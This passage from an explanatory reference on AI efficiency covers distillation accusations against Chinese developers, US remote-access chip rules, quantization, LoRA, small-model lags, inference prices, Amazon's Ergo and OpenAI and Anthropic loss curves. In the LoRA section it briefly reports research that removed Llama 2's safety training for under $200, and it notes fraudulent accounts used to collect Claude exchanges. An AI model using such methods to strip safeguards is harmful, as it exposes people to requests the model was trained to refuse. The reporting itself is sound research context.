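Distillation, in which developers train a model on a more capable model's answers, may also explain the small gap. As with other synthetic data, the stronger model's compute goes uncounted, so Chinese models would look more efficient than they are.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. When reviewers for *Nature* raised the question, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It conceded that V3's base version was trained on web pages that would have included some text generated by other companies' models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek.

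Nobody outside these companies can check how much the practice contributed. It can't have supplied much of the 33 trillion tokens in V4-Pro's pretraining data. But later training uses far less data, and a modest number of good examples can make a large difference there.

Better evidence came once US companies made distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is one anonymous account of one company, but it suggests that at least some Chinese developers depended on US models' answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S.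 Tightens Access to Chips* likewise describes tactics the companies had long relied on.

### The rule on overseas data centers

Export controls originally covered the shipment of chips, not their use over the internet, so a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore without importing any. In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced a bill to extend the controls to such use, and the House of Representatives passed it.

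The US Commerce Department acted first, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips meant for a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. Data centers abroad must identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China and Russia (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

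Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that the company expects this interval to double to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. A training run of fixed size takes twice as long on half the chips, so the estimate would make sense if about half of Moonshot's compute were abroad, though the company has not published the figure. The rule allows for licenses, so Moonshot may not lose all of its overseas compute. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap between Chinese models and their competitors at up to nine months.

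Losing Chinese customers has mattered less to Nvidia than it once would have. The company forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027, assuming no sales of data-center compute to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Z.AI has done what advocates of efficiency would recommend. On 23 November 2026 it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. Z.AI still plans a larger model, GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, but one of the people who spoke to Reuters said the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

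## Small open-weight models on a single machine

Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3, but few people own a machine that can hold its 671 billion parameters. Smaller open-weight models, whose trained parameters are also free to download, fit on a gaming graphics card or a good laptop. Their usefulness depends largely on three techniques. Quantization stores a trained model with fewer bits per number, LoRA adapts a model using little memory, and distillation trains a small model on a large one's outputs.

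### Quantization

At 16 bits per parameter, 8 billion parameters take 16 GB of memory. In a 4-bit format such as NVFP4, they take about 4.5 GB, because the scale factors add half a bit to each parameter.

A quantized model also runs faster, because the chip has to read every parameter from its main memory to produce each token. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, reads about 1.8 terabytes per second. For a single user running a model with 8 billion parameters, that allows at most about 110 tokens per second at 16 bits per parameter and 400 at 4.5 bits. The card has 32 GB of memory, so a model with 33 billion parameters doesn't fit at 16 bits (66 GB) but fits easily at 4.5 bits (19 GB).

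Quantizing a model to 4 bits usually reduces its quality only slightly. Eldar Kurtic and colleagues compared quantized versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models with the originals in *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (2025), using more than 500,000 test runs. Well-tuned 8-bit integer versions lost 1–3% of their accuracy, and versions that stored only the parameters in 4 bits did about as well. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found similar results for models that reason at length, but also that going below 4 bits was risky, especially on hard problems.

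Small models may become harder to compress. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Tanishq Kumar and colleagues found that quantization after training harms models more when they have been trained on more text per parameter. Today's small models are trained on very large amounts of text, so they tolerate less rounding error in each parameter.

### LoRA

Developers adapt a model to a new task by training it further on examples of that task, which is called fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. In 2021, Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to each weight matrix.

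Full fine-tuning of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns adjusts all 16,777,216 of its entries. LoRA instead learns two thin matrices, one of 4,096 × 16 and one of 16 × 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The product has the full 4,096 × 4,096 shape, but the two thin matrices together contain only 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer. The 16 is called the rank, and it limits how complicated the change to the original matrix can be.

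Training needs about 16 bytes of memory for every parameter it adjusts. These hold the parameter, its gradient (the direction in which to move it), a more precise copy of the parameter, and two running averages for the AdamW optimizer. The table applies this figure to Llama-3 8B.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters trained | 8 billion | 42 million |
| Memory for training them | 128 GB | 0.7 GB |
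| Memory for the frozen model at 4.5 bits | none | 4.5 GB |

LoRA and full fine-tuning both need memory for the examples they are processing, but LoRA still fits on a gaming GPU, while full fine-tuning needs at least two data-center GPUs.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, has the best recent measurements of LoRA's quality. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that it adjusted all the layers, not just attention. It fell behind on datasets with more information than its thin matrices could hold. In reinforcement learning it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, probably because each attempt gives the model little information beyond whether it succeeded.

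Cheap fine-tuning can also undo a developer's safety training. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used LoRA on a single GPU, for under $200, to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model until it refused almost no harmful requests.

### Distillation

In ordinary training, a model sees only the word that actually came next, such as "coffee" in "She poured milk into her coffee". A larger model, called the teacher, might give "coffee" a probability of 0.5, "tea" 0.3 and "cup" 0.1. A small model, called the student, learns more from the same sentence if it learns to match these probabilities. If the teacher's probabilities aren't available, the student can still learn from the text the teacher writes.

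DeepSeek did this with R1. It collected about 800,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning, and trained several smaller models on them, including Qwen2.5 32B from the Chinese company Alibaba. The following scores are on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The first and third appear in Epoch AI's data on small models, and the other two come from DeepSeek.

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
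| Qwen2.5 32B, Alibaba's own chat version | 47 |
| The same base model after reinforcement learning | 55 |
| The same base model after learning from R1 | 62 |
| R1, the teacher | 71.5 |

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model from the same starting point. In distillation, the model wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities that a larger teacher model gave each token. This took 1,800 GPU-hours and brought the small model to 63.3% on GPQA Diamond, almost 10 points behind its teacher. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learned by trial and error, took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 61.3%.

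Assuming DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them twice would have taken about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, a two-thousandth of the compute used to train V3, the model behind R1. Distillation takes so little compute because the larger model has already been trained.

A model trained on another model's output can occasionally outperform it. Microsoft trained Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, largely on synthetic text, much of it from GPT-4o. In Epoch AI's data, Phi-4 scores 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Microsoft had filtered and checked the text, which adds information that GPT-4o's raw answers lack.

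### Hooker's case against size

Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, has argued that the field puts too much faith in size. Her *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) describes the link between training compute and performance as highly uncertain and rapidly changing. She cites Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with more than 22 times as many parameters. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she also cites Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters, and finds a systematic trend of smaller models beating larger ones in two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

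The number of parameters is clearly a poor guide when the models come from different years. But a small model can take a lot of compute to train, as the formula C = 6ND shows:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 2 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
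| Llama-3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10^23 |

Training Llama-3 8B took about a fifth as much compute as Falcon and nearly twice as much as BLOOM. The reduction from Falcon is much smaller than the difference in size would suggest. Meta reported 1.3 million GPU-hours for Llama-3 8B, which would cost $2.6 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. A small laboratory could not have trained this model, though it can easily run it.

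Falcon's 19 tokens per parameter are close to Chinchilla's usual ratio, while Meta used about a hundred times that ratio for Llama-3 8B. By Hoffmann's formula for loss, a 26-billion-parameter model trained on 2.3 trillion tokens would have matched Llama-3 8B with the least training compute, about half of what Meta used. Meta in effect doubled the training compute to get a model less than a third of the size. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so the smaller model makes up for its extra training compute once users have generated about 10 trillion tokens with it, which makes the trade worthwhile for a popular model.

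The same formula predicts a loss of 1.88 for Falcon and 1.95 for Llama-3 8B, so Falcon should have been slightly better if both had used the same text and methods. It apparently did better on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam. Falcon's developers reported that it beat GPT-3.5, which scored 70%, while Meta reported 68.4% for the chat version of Llama-3 8B. Where Llama-3 8B does better, the most likely reasons are better text and better training after pretraining. Meta used Llama 2, an older family that includes some larger models, to help build the filters that selected the text.

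A fairer test of size compares models from the same year that were trained with the same methods. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on roughly the same amount of text and reported scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, of 48% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 66% for 70 billion and 73% for 405 billion. Hooker is right that an old model's size or compute is a poor guide to how it compares with a new one, which matters for any regulation that uses a fixed compute threshold. But the examples don't show that additional compute has stopped helping developers who use current methods.

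### How far a gaming card trails the frontier

In 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models of any size. It concluded that anyone with an RTX 5090, which it priced at under $2,500, could match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data include these pairs:

| Test | Leading model | First small model to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (47%) | Qwen2.5 32B, September 2024 (47%) | 7 months |
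| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (77%) | Qwen3 30B, April 2025 (78%) | 6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | o1, December 2024 (52) | Qwen3 30B, July 2025 version (53) | 8 months |
| LMArena rating | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (1,367) | Qwen3 30B, July 2025 version (1,382) | 9 months |

Of the four, LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, has the longest lag. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. It may also be longer because developers and leaderboards usually test models at higher precision than a gaming card can hold.

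These data end in August 2025, but aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which imec, a Belgian research institute, gave several models 64 real programming tasks. A model that fits on one GPU solved roughly a third of them. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, the largest open-weight model in the original test, each solved 40. GLM-5.2 needed a server with eight B200 chips.

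Within the same month, imec added Moonshot's Kimi K3, which solved 86.4% of the tasks. The tasks come from a public benchmark, however, and may have been in K3's training data. The model's parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, so it needed eight of the newer B300 chips, and it was about eight times slower than Anthropic's coding service. By mid-2026, then, open-weight models had caught up with a leading closed model on these tasks, but those small enough to run on a single GPU were still behind.

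Owning the hardware doesn't save much money, because a company has to buy enough GPUs for its busiest hour and pay for them even when they are idle. aistack cites average utilization of 15–22% for companies' internal programming tools. At 20%, each token costs five times what it would on a machine that is always busy. A commercial provider can use the same chips for customers whose busy hours differ, and this advantage grows with the number of customers. imec thinks most organizations have better reasons for owning GPUs than saving money, such as data that must stay on site.

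### The falling price of inference

Most people without a data center use someone else's, and the price of doing so has fallen very quickly. Across six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, so work that cost $1,000 one year would have cost $25 the next. The data cover April 2023 to March 2025. The fastest declines came in the final year, so Epoch AI is less sure that those will continue.

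*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, measures the cost of running a whole benchmark and finds a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of the difference is probably that a reasoning model can cost less per token but more per answer, because it writes many more tokens before it answers. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, the paper attributes about a threefold decline each year to better algorithms.

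They also found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, which explains how prices can appear to rise and fall at once. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) shows that list prices for flagship models fell and then rose, and that Google's prices tripled each year. Tunguz follows the newest model in each range, whose abilities keep improving, while the other two estimates hold performance fixed.

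Prices for a given level of ability were still falling in late 2026. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* lists two announcements. OpenAI said in September that GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. In October, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, which was about 75% cheaper to run than Haiku 4.5. Both figures come from the companies selling the models, which choose what to compare.

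The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that shifting from larger training runs to longer reasoning imposes a lasting cost, because developers can spread the cost of training over many users but have to pay for inference each time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replied that this cost may not last if the price of reaching a given ability keeps falling this fast. Falling prices would help people who can wait a year, but not those who need the newest abilities now.

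### Amazon's Ergo

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model for programming and other long tasks. It is a recent test of how much ability a buyer gives up for a lower price. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active at a time, and that Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens.

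Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on programming tasks from its own businesses, which it kept out of the training data. Ergo passed 65.4% of them at an average cost of $1.41 per attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%, and Amazon puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus's (The Rundown AI, *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026), so Opus would cost about $14 per attempt.

Including failed attempts, Ergo costs $2.16 for each task it passes and Opus about $17, so Ergo is nearly eight times cheaper instead of ten. The time people spend on failures matters more. If each failure takes $64 worth of an engineer's time, the two models cost the same overall, and above that Opus is cheaper. But if an automatic test can detect the failures, a company can try Ergo first and send only the failed tasks to Opus. This would cost about $6.30 per task and pass at least as many tasks as Opus alone.

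The tenfold saving also depends on the task. Adam Bien, a programmer, had both models prepare a podcast's web page. He reports in *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents* that Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35 and Opus cost $1.04, a three- to fivefold difference. Ergo's page had 20 verified links and Opus's had 32. Bien ran each model only once, but the ratio is plausible because Opus's list prices per token are four to seven times higher than Ergo's.

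In Amazon's other results, the ranking of Ergo and Opus depends on the test. On DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, the cheaper Ergo scored 74.2% and Opus 71.3%. On Amazon's set of very long tasks, Ergo passed 20.5% and Opus 60.1%. Ergo beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous generation of closed models, on Amazon's private programming tasks, which fits the pattern of open models trailing by a generation.

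Ergo has open weights, but it is too large for a single ordinary machine. Its smallest official file is 626 GB, according to Gupta in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*. That file already uses only about 4.6 bits per parameter, and it would fill the memory of 20 gaming cards. The official guides start with a server of eight H200 or B200 chips, which sells for $400,000 to $500,000. In one test, running Ergo privately cost about twice what Amazon charges, so Amazon can give the model away and still make money from running it.

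### Using, adapting and training

Efficient techniques have made models much cheaper to use and adapt, but training a competitive one from scratch is still far beyond most people's budgets.

A capable model now costs a few dollars per million tokens to use through a paid service, while a graphics card that can run a weaker one privately costs about $2,500. Unlike a paid service, a downloaded model lets researchers examine its internal calculations, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later, and keep using it if the developer withdraws it. According to Gupta, 42% of businesses surveyed by the research firm Futurum have open-weight models in production, mostly for routine and sensitive work.

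Adapting an existing model can be cheap. For s1, researchers at Stanford and other institutions fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. The training took about seven H100-hours, or roughly $20 at the rental price that nanochat's leaderboard assumes. In Epoch AI's data, the resulting model scores 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47% for the original, though part of the gain comes from making the model reason for longer. But the researchers depended on one large company for the model and another for the reasoning. Licenses also limit what people may do with a model. Anyone can modify and redistribute Ergo under Amazon's conditions, but a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement to sell access to it.

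An RTX 5090 can run Llama-3 8B at hundreds of tokens per second, but it would take about 270 years to train the model. This assumes that the training program uses 40% of the roughly 210 trillion FLOP per second the card can do in 16-bit arithmetic. Someone with $40 can train a model like GPT-2, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. People who adapt open-weight models therefore still depend on companies that can afford to train them and are willing to publish them.

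## Falling pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

The developers with the most chips also work on efficiency, but for years they published little that would let outsiders measure their gains. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released several years of data on their models' pretraining loss. In both datasets, loss fell faster in 2026, and researchers disagree about the cause.

### OpenAI's record

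OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the first record on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which also proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss. The record covers 13 base models (models that have only been through pretraining), starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training.

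*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and a probability of 25% gives 1.39. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens in the test, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity.

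GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models assigned the correct token an average probability (geometric mean) of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, where the average would be about 50%.

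In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This ratio is uncertain because the second period is less than a year long. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

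Part of the contrast could come from how loss is measured. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens contain more text, so they are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. Loss would then have fallen more before 2026 than the reported figures show, but a tokenizer change made in 2024 can't explain the fall in 2026.

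Toby Ord raised another objection, that recent models train with more emphasis on code and so do better on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov checked this with 19 open-weight models. Their losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to the results. That weakens Ord's objection, though OpenAI may have changed its training text in ways that the open developers did not. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small.

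### Anthropic's record

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan also led the 2020 work on how to divide a training budget, which the Chinchilla rule later replaced. Anthropic's loss curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026) says it ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and was considerably more capable than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

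Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because they measure loss on different data. In an update reported by Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than at OpenAI. One reason is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration may therefore be due as much to its slow progress before 2026 as to its faster progress that year.

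### Why the curve can't separate the causes

The acceleration is surprising given the scaling law from earlier in this reference, L = A·C^(−α) + L0. If a developer's effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) grows at a steady rate, the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall in total loss should get smaller. For that yearly fall to become seven times larger, the growth rate of effective compute, measured in logarithms, must have risen more than sevenfold. This is true for any floor L0 and exponent α, provided that both stay the same.

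The amount of growth depends on the floor, and OpenAI's code may be much more or less predictable than ordinary text. The table assumes that loss fell from 0.90 to 0.76 and that α is 0.155, the value used earlier.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss before | Reducible loss after | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 3-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 6-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 16-fold |
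| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 58-fold |

The exponent is uncertain too. With α = 0.057, the older value, even a floor of zero implies 19-fold growth.

Suppose the true figure is 16. OpenAI could have used 16 times as much compute with its old methods, four times as much with methods four times as efficient, or the same amount with methods 16 times as efficient. Each would put the new model at the same point on the chart. Raschka would like to see the chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of the date. That would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs, but it wouldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

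### Larger runs and a backlog of research

Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. If the loss has a floor of 0.5, a fall of 0.022 a year requires effective compute to grow only about 1.4-fold a year, much less than the 4.4-fold annual growth in training compute across the field.

OpenAI seems to have used some of its efficiency gains to make models cheaper. GPT-4o had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 but launched at $5 per million input tokens, compared with GPT-4's $30. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, reached a loss of 0.876 but cost $75 per million input tokens.

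In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that public information explains most of the break in 2026. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research, and then trained a few models, each larger than the last, with compute it already had.

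This explanation fits the timing of METR's breakpoint. It also explains why Anthropic's curve bends less, since Anthropic had no comparable pause. gw treats it as the default unless another explanation proves better. If it is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out, which the next few models will help test.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did not need enormous training runs. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. 凤凰网 reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 10^25, so these models used at most about ten times as much. However, McCandlish's figure is only an upper limit, and Anthropic's training runs could have grown a great deal from one model to the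 next while staying below it.

### Better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) directly compared how much data and models contributed to pretraining progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo 2. The earliest text was the kind GPT-2 was trained on, and the latest came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to pick out useful pages.

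They trained combinations of recipes and texts with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the six years, and better models gave 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them implies a total gain of about 44, or nearly twofold a year.

The experiment used roughly a millionth of the compute in a frontier training run, and Patel and Han warn against applying the ratio to runs that large. Bad text wastes a larger share of a small model's capacity than of a large one's, and strict filtering may leave a large model so little text that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Much of the research on models also makes large training runs possible, for example by preventing the parameters from becoming unstable or the memory from running out. A test at 10^19 FLOP shows little of that benefit.

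The experiment also exposes a weakness in OpenAI's chart. A model best predicts the kind of text it was trained on, so Patel and Han, who were changing the training text, didn't compare their models by loss on a fixed text. OpenAI's chart makes that comparison. If the company added more code to its training data, or code more like its own, the loss would fall even if the model hardly improved at anything else. Ivanov's results suggest that such changes don't explain the whole decline, but they can't rule out that explanation for OpenAI.

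### AI doing AI research

Many people suspect AI systems are now speeding up the research that produces their successors. The main evidence comes from Anthropic, which announced in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In a private version of the report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR read that version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast.

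The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Nobody credited the first acceleration to AI assistance, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. The second could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, which Anthropic achieved later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of this argument. Three of its four measures sped up with the reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models.

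This is a strong objection to treating Anthropic's faster progress as proof of AI-driven research. But it doesn't explain the fall in pretraining loss, because developers measure that loss before reinforcement learning begins.

AI assistance could have contributed through any of the other causes. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different texts and comparing the results. If AI agents found a better mix of text, the gain would come from both AI assistance and better data. The public evidence doesn't show how much of OpenAI's fall in loss came about this way. The backlog seems the best-supported explanation for the sharp break, since it also explains the flat years before.

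### Capability gains that loss misses

Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what developers gain. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article. The score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
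|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

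Ivanov estimated this effect for open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about half their progress came from outside pretraining.

OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but neither ECI nor METR's index shows a break at that point. METR's index comes from the evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

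On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note, which Techkoll describes. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but on a benchmark a model can write thousands of tokens and try again after a mistake. The researchers think that models differ in how effectively they use those tokens, and that developers can improve this without changing loss much. The balance between better prediction and better use of tokens has varied among OpenAI's models. If the company mostly improved the use of tokens up to 2025 and mostly improved prediction in 2026, the capability indices could have risen at a steady pace throughout.

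The note presents a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. The hypothesis fits the data on GPT-4o and o3 well, but the indices could also have missed an acceleration, because the same evaluators found that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

The published loss curves cover only pretraining. A method that let reinforcement learning use a tenth of the compute would not show up in them, nor would one that let a model reach an answer in fewer tokens.

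### Compute for experiments

The cost of the final training run is a poor guide to the cost of finding better methods. DeepSeek got about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP from each chip-hour, which it priced at $2. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $170 million, less than 2% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the rest went to serving customers, and some went to other models and research.

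Epoch AI estimates that, of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, about $5 billion went to research and development, and that the final training runs of released models accounted for only a minority of that $5 billion. Most of the rest paid for experiments and for models that OpenAI never released. Justin Lin was describing the lack of such a research budget when he complained that Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers.

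Research compute matters especially for scale-dependent techniques, which may look useless in a small test. With the compute for one run of 10^26 FLOP, a developer can do a hundred trials of 10^24 FLOP, each using nearly a third of the compute that DeepSeek needed to train V3. A university couldn't find a technique that requires such trials, but it could adopt the technique if somebody published it.

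It is less clear how much a shortage of research compute would hold back AI systems that do research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic has already roughly doubled its speed through more research labor without compute holding it back, which counts against the strongest claims about a compute bottleneck. Davidson still thinks a bottleneck could appear later, particularly if progress depends on methods that only work in larger runs.

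### Methods that stay secret

Google researchers published the Transformer, DeepMind researchers published the Chinchilla rule, and Dao and colleagues released the code for FlashAttention. DeepSeek described V3 in enough detail for others to copy its main ideas. A developer with few chips could use each technique soon after its inventors did.

Pachocki gives OpenAI's 2026 loss results but not the methods behind them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* says that publishing even the results took some consideration, because they show competitors where the company stands. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of the company's research speed. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate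 other AI developers".

Keeping a method unpublished is a reasonable commercial decision, and there may be a safety argument for it too, since a published shortcut would also help a careless developer. But if unpublished methods drive the gains in efficiency, cheaper techniques no longer spread by default. Customers may still get lower prices if the developer chooses to offer them, but other researchers can't use the methods to train their own models.

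Some techniques spread despite secrecy. Researchers change employers, other teams rediscover the same ideas, and Chinese developers still publish a good deal. Ivanov estimates that the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, about 80% of the 16.6 points that Epoch AI found for the frontier as a whole. Open developers were therefore falling behind fairly slowly. But those data end in July 2026, so they include only the first few months of the steep fall in OpenAI's loss and none of the models that OpenAI and Anthropic had still not released in November.

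## Whether cheaper techniques spread capability or concentrate it

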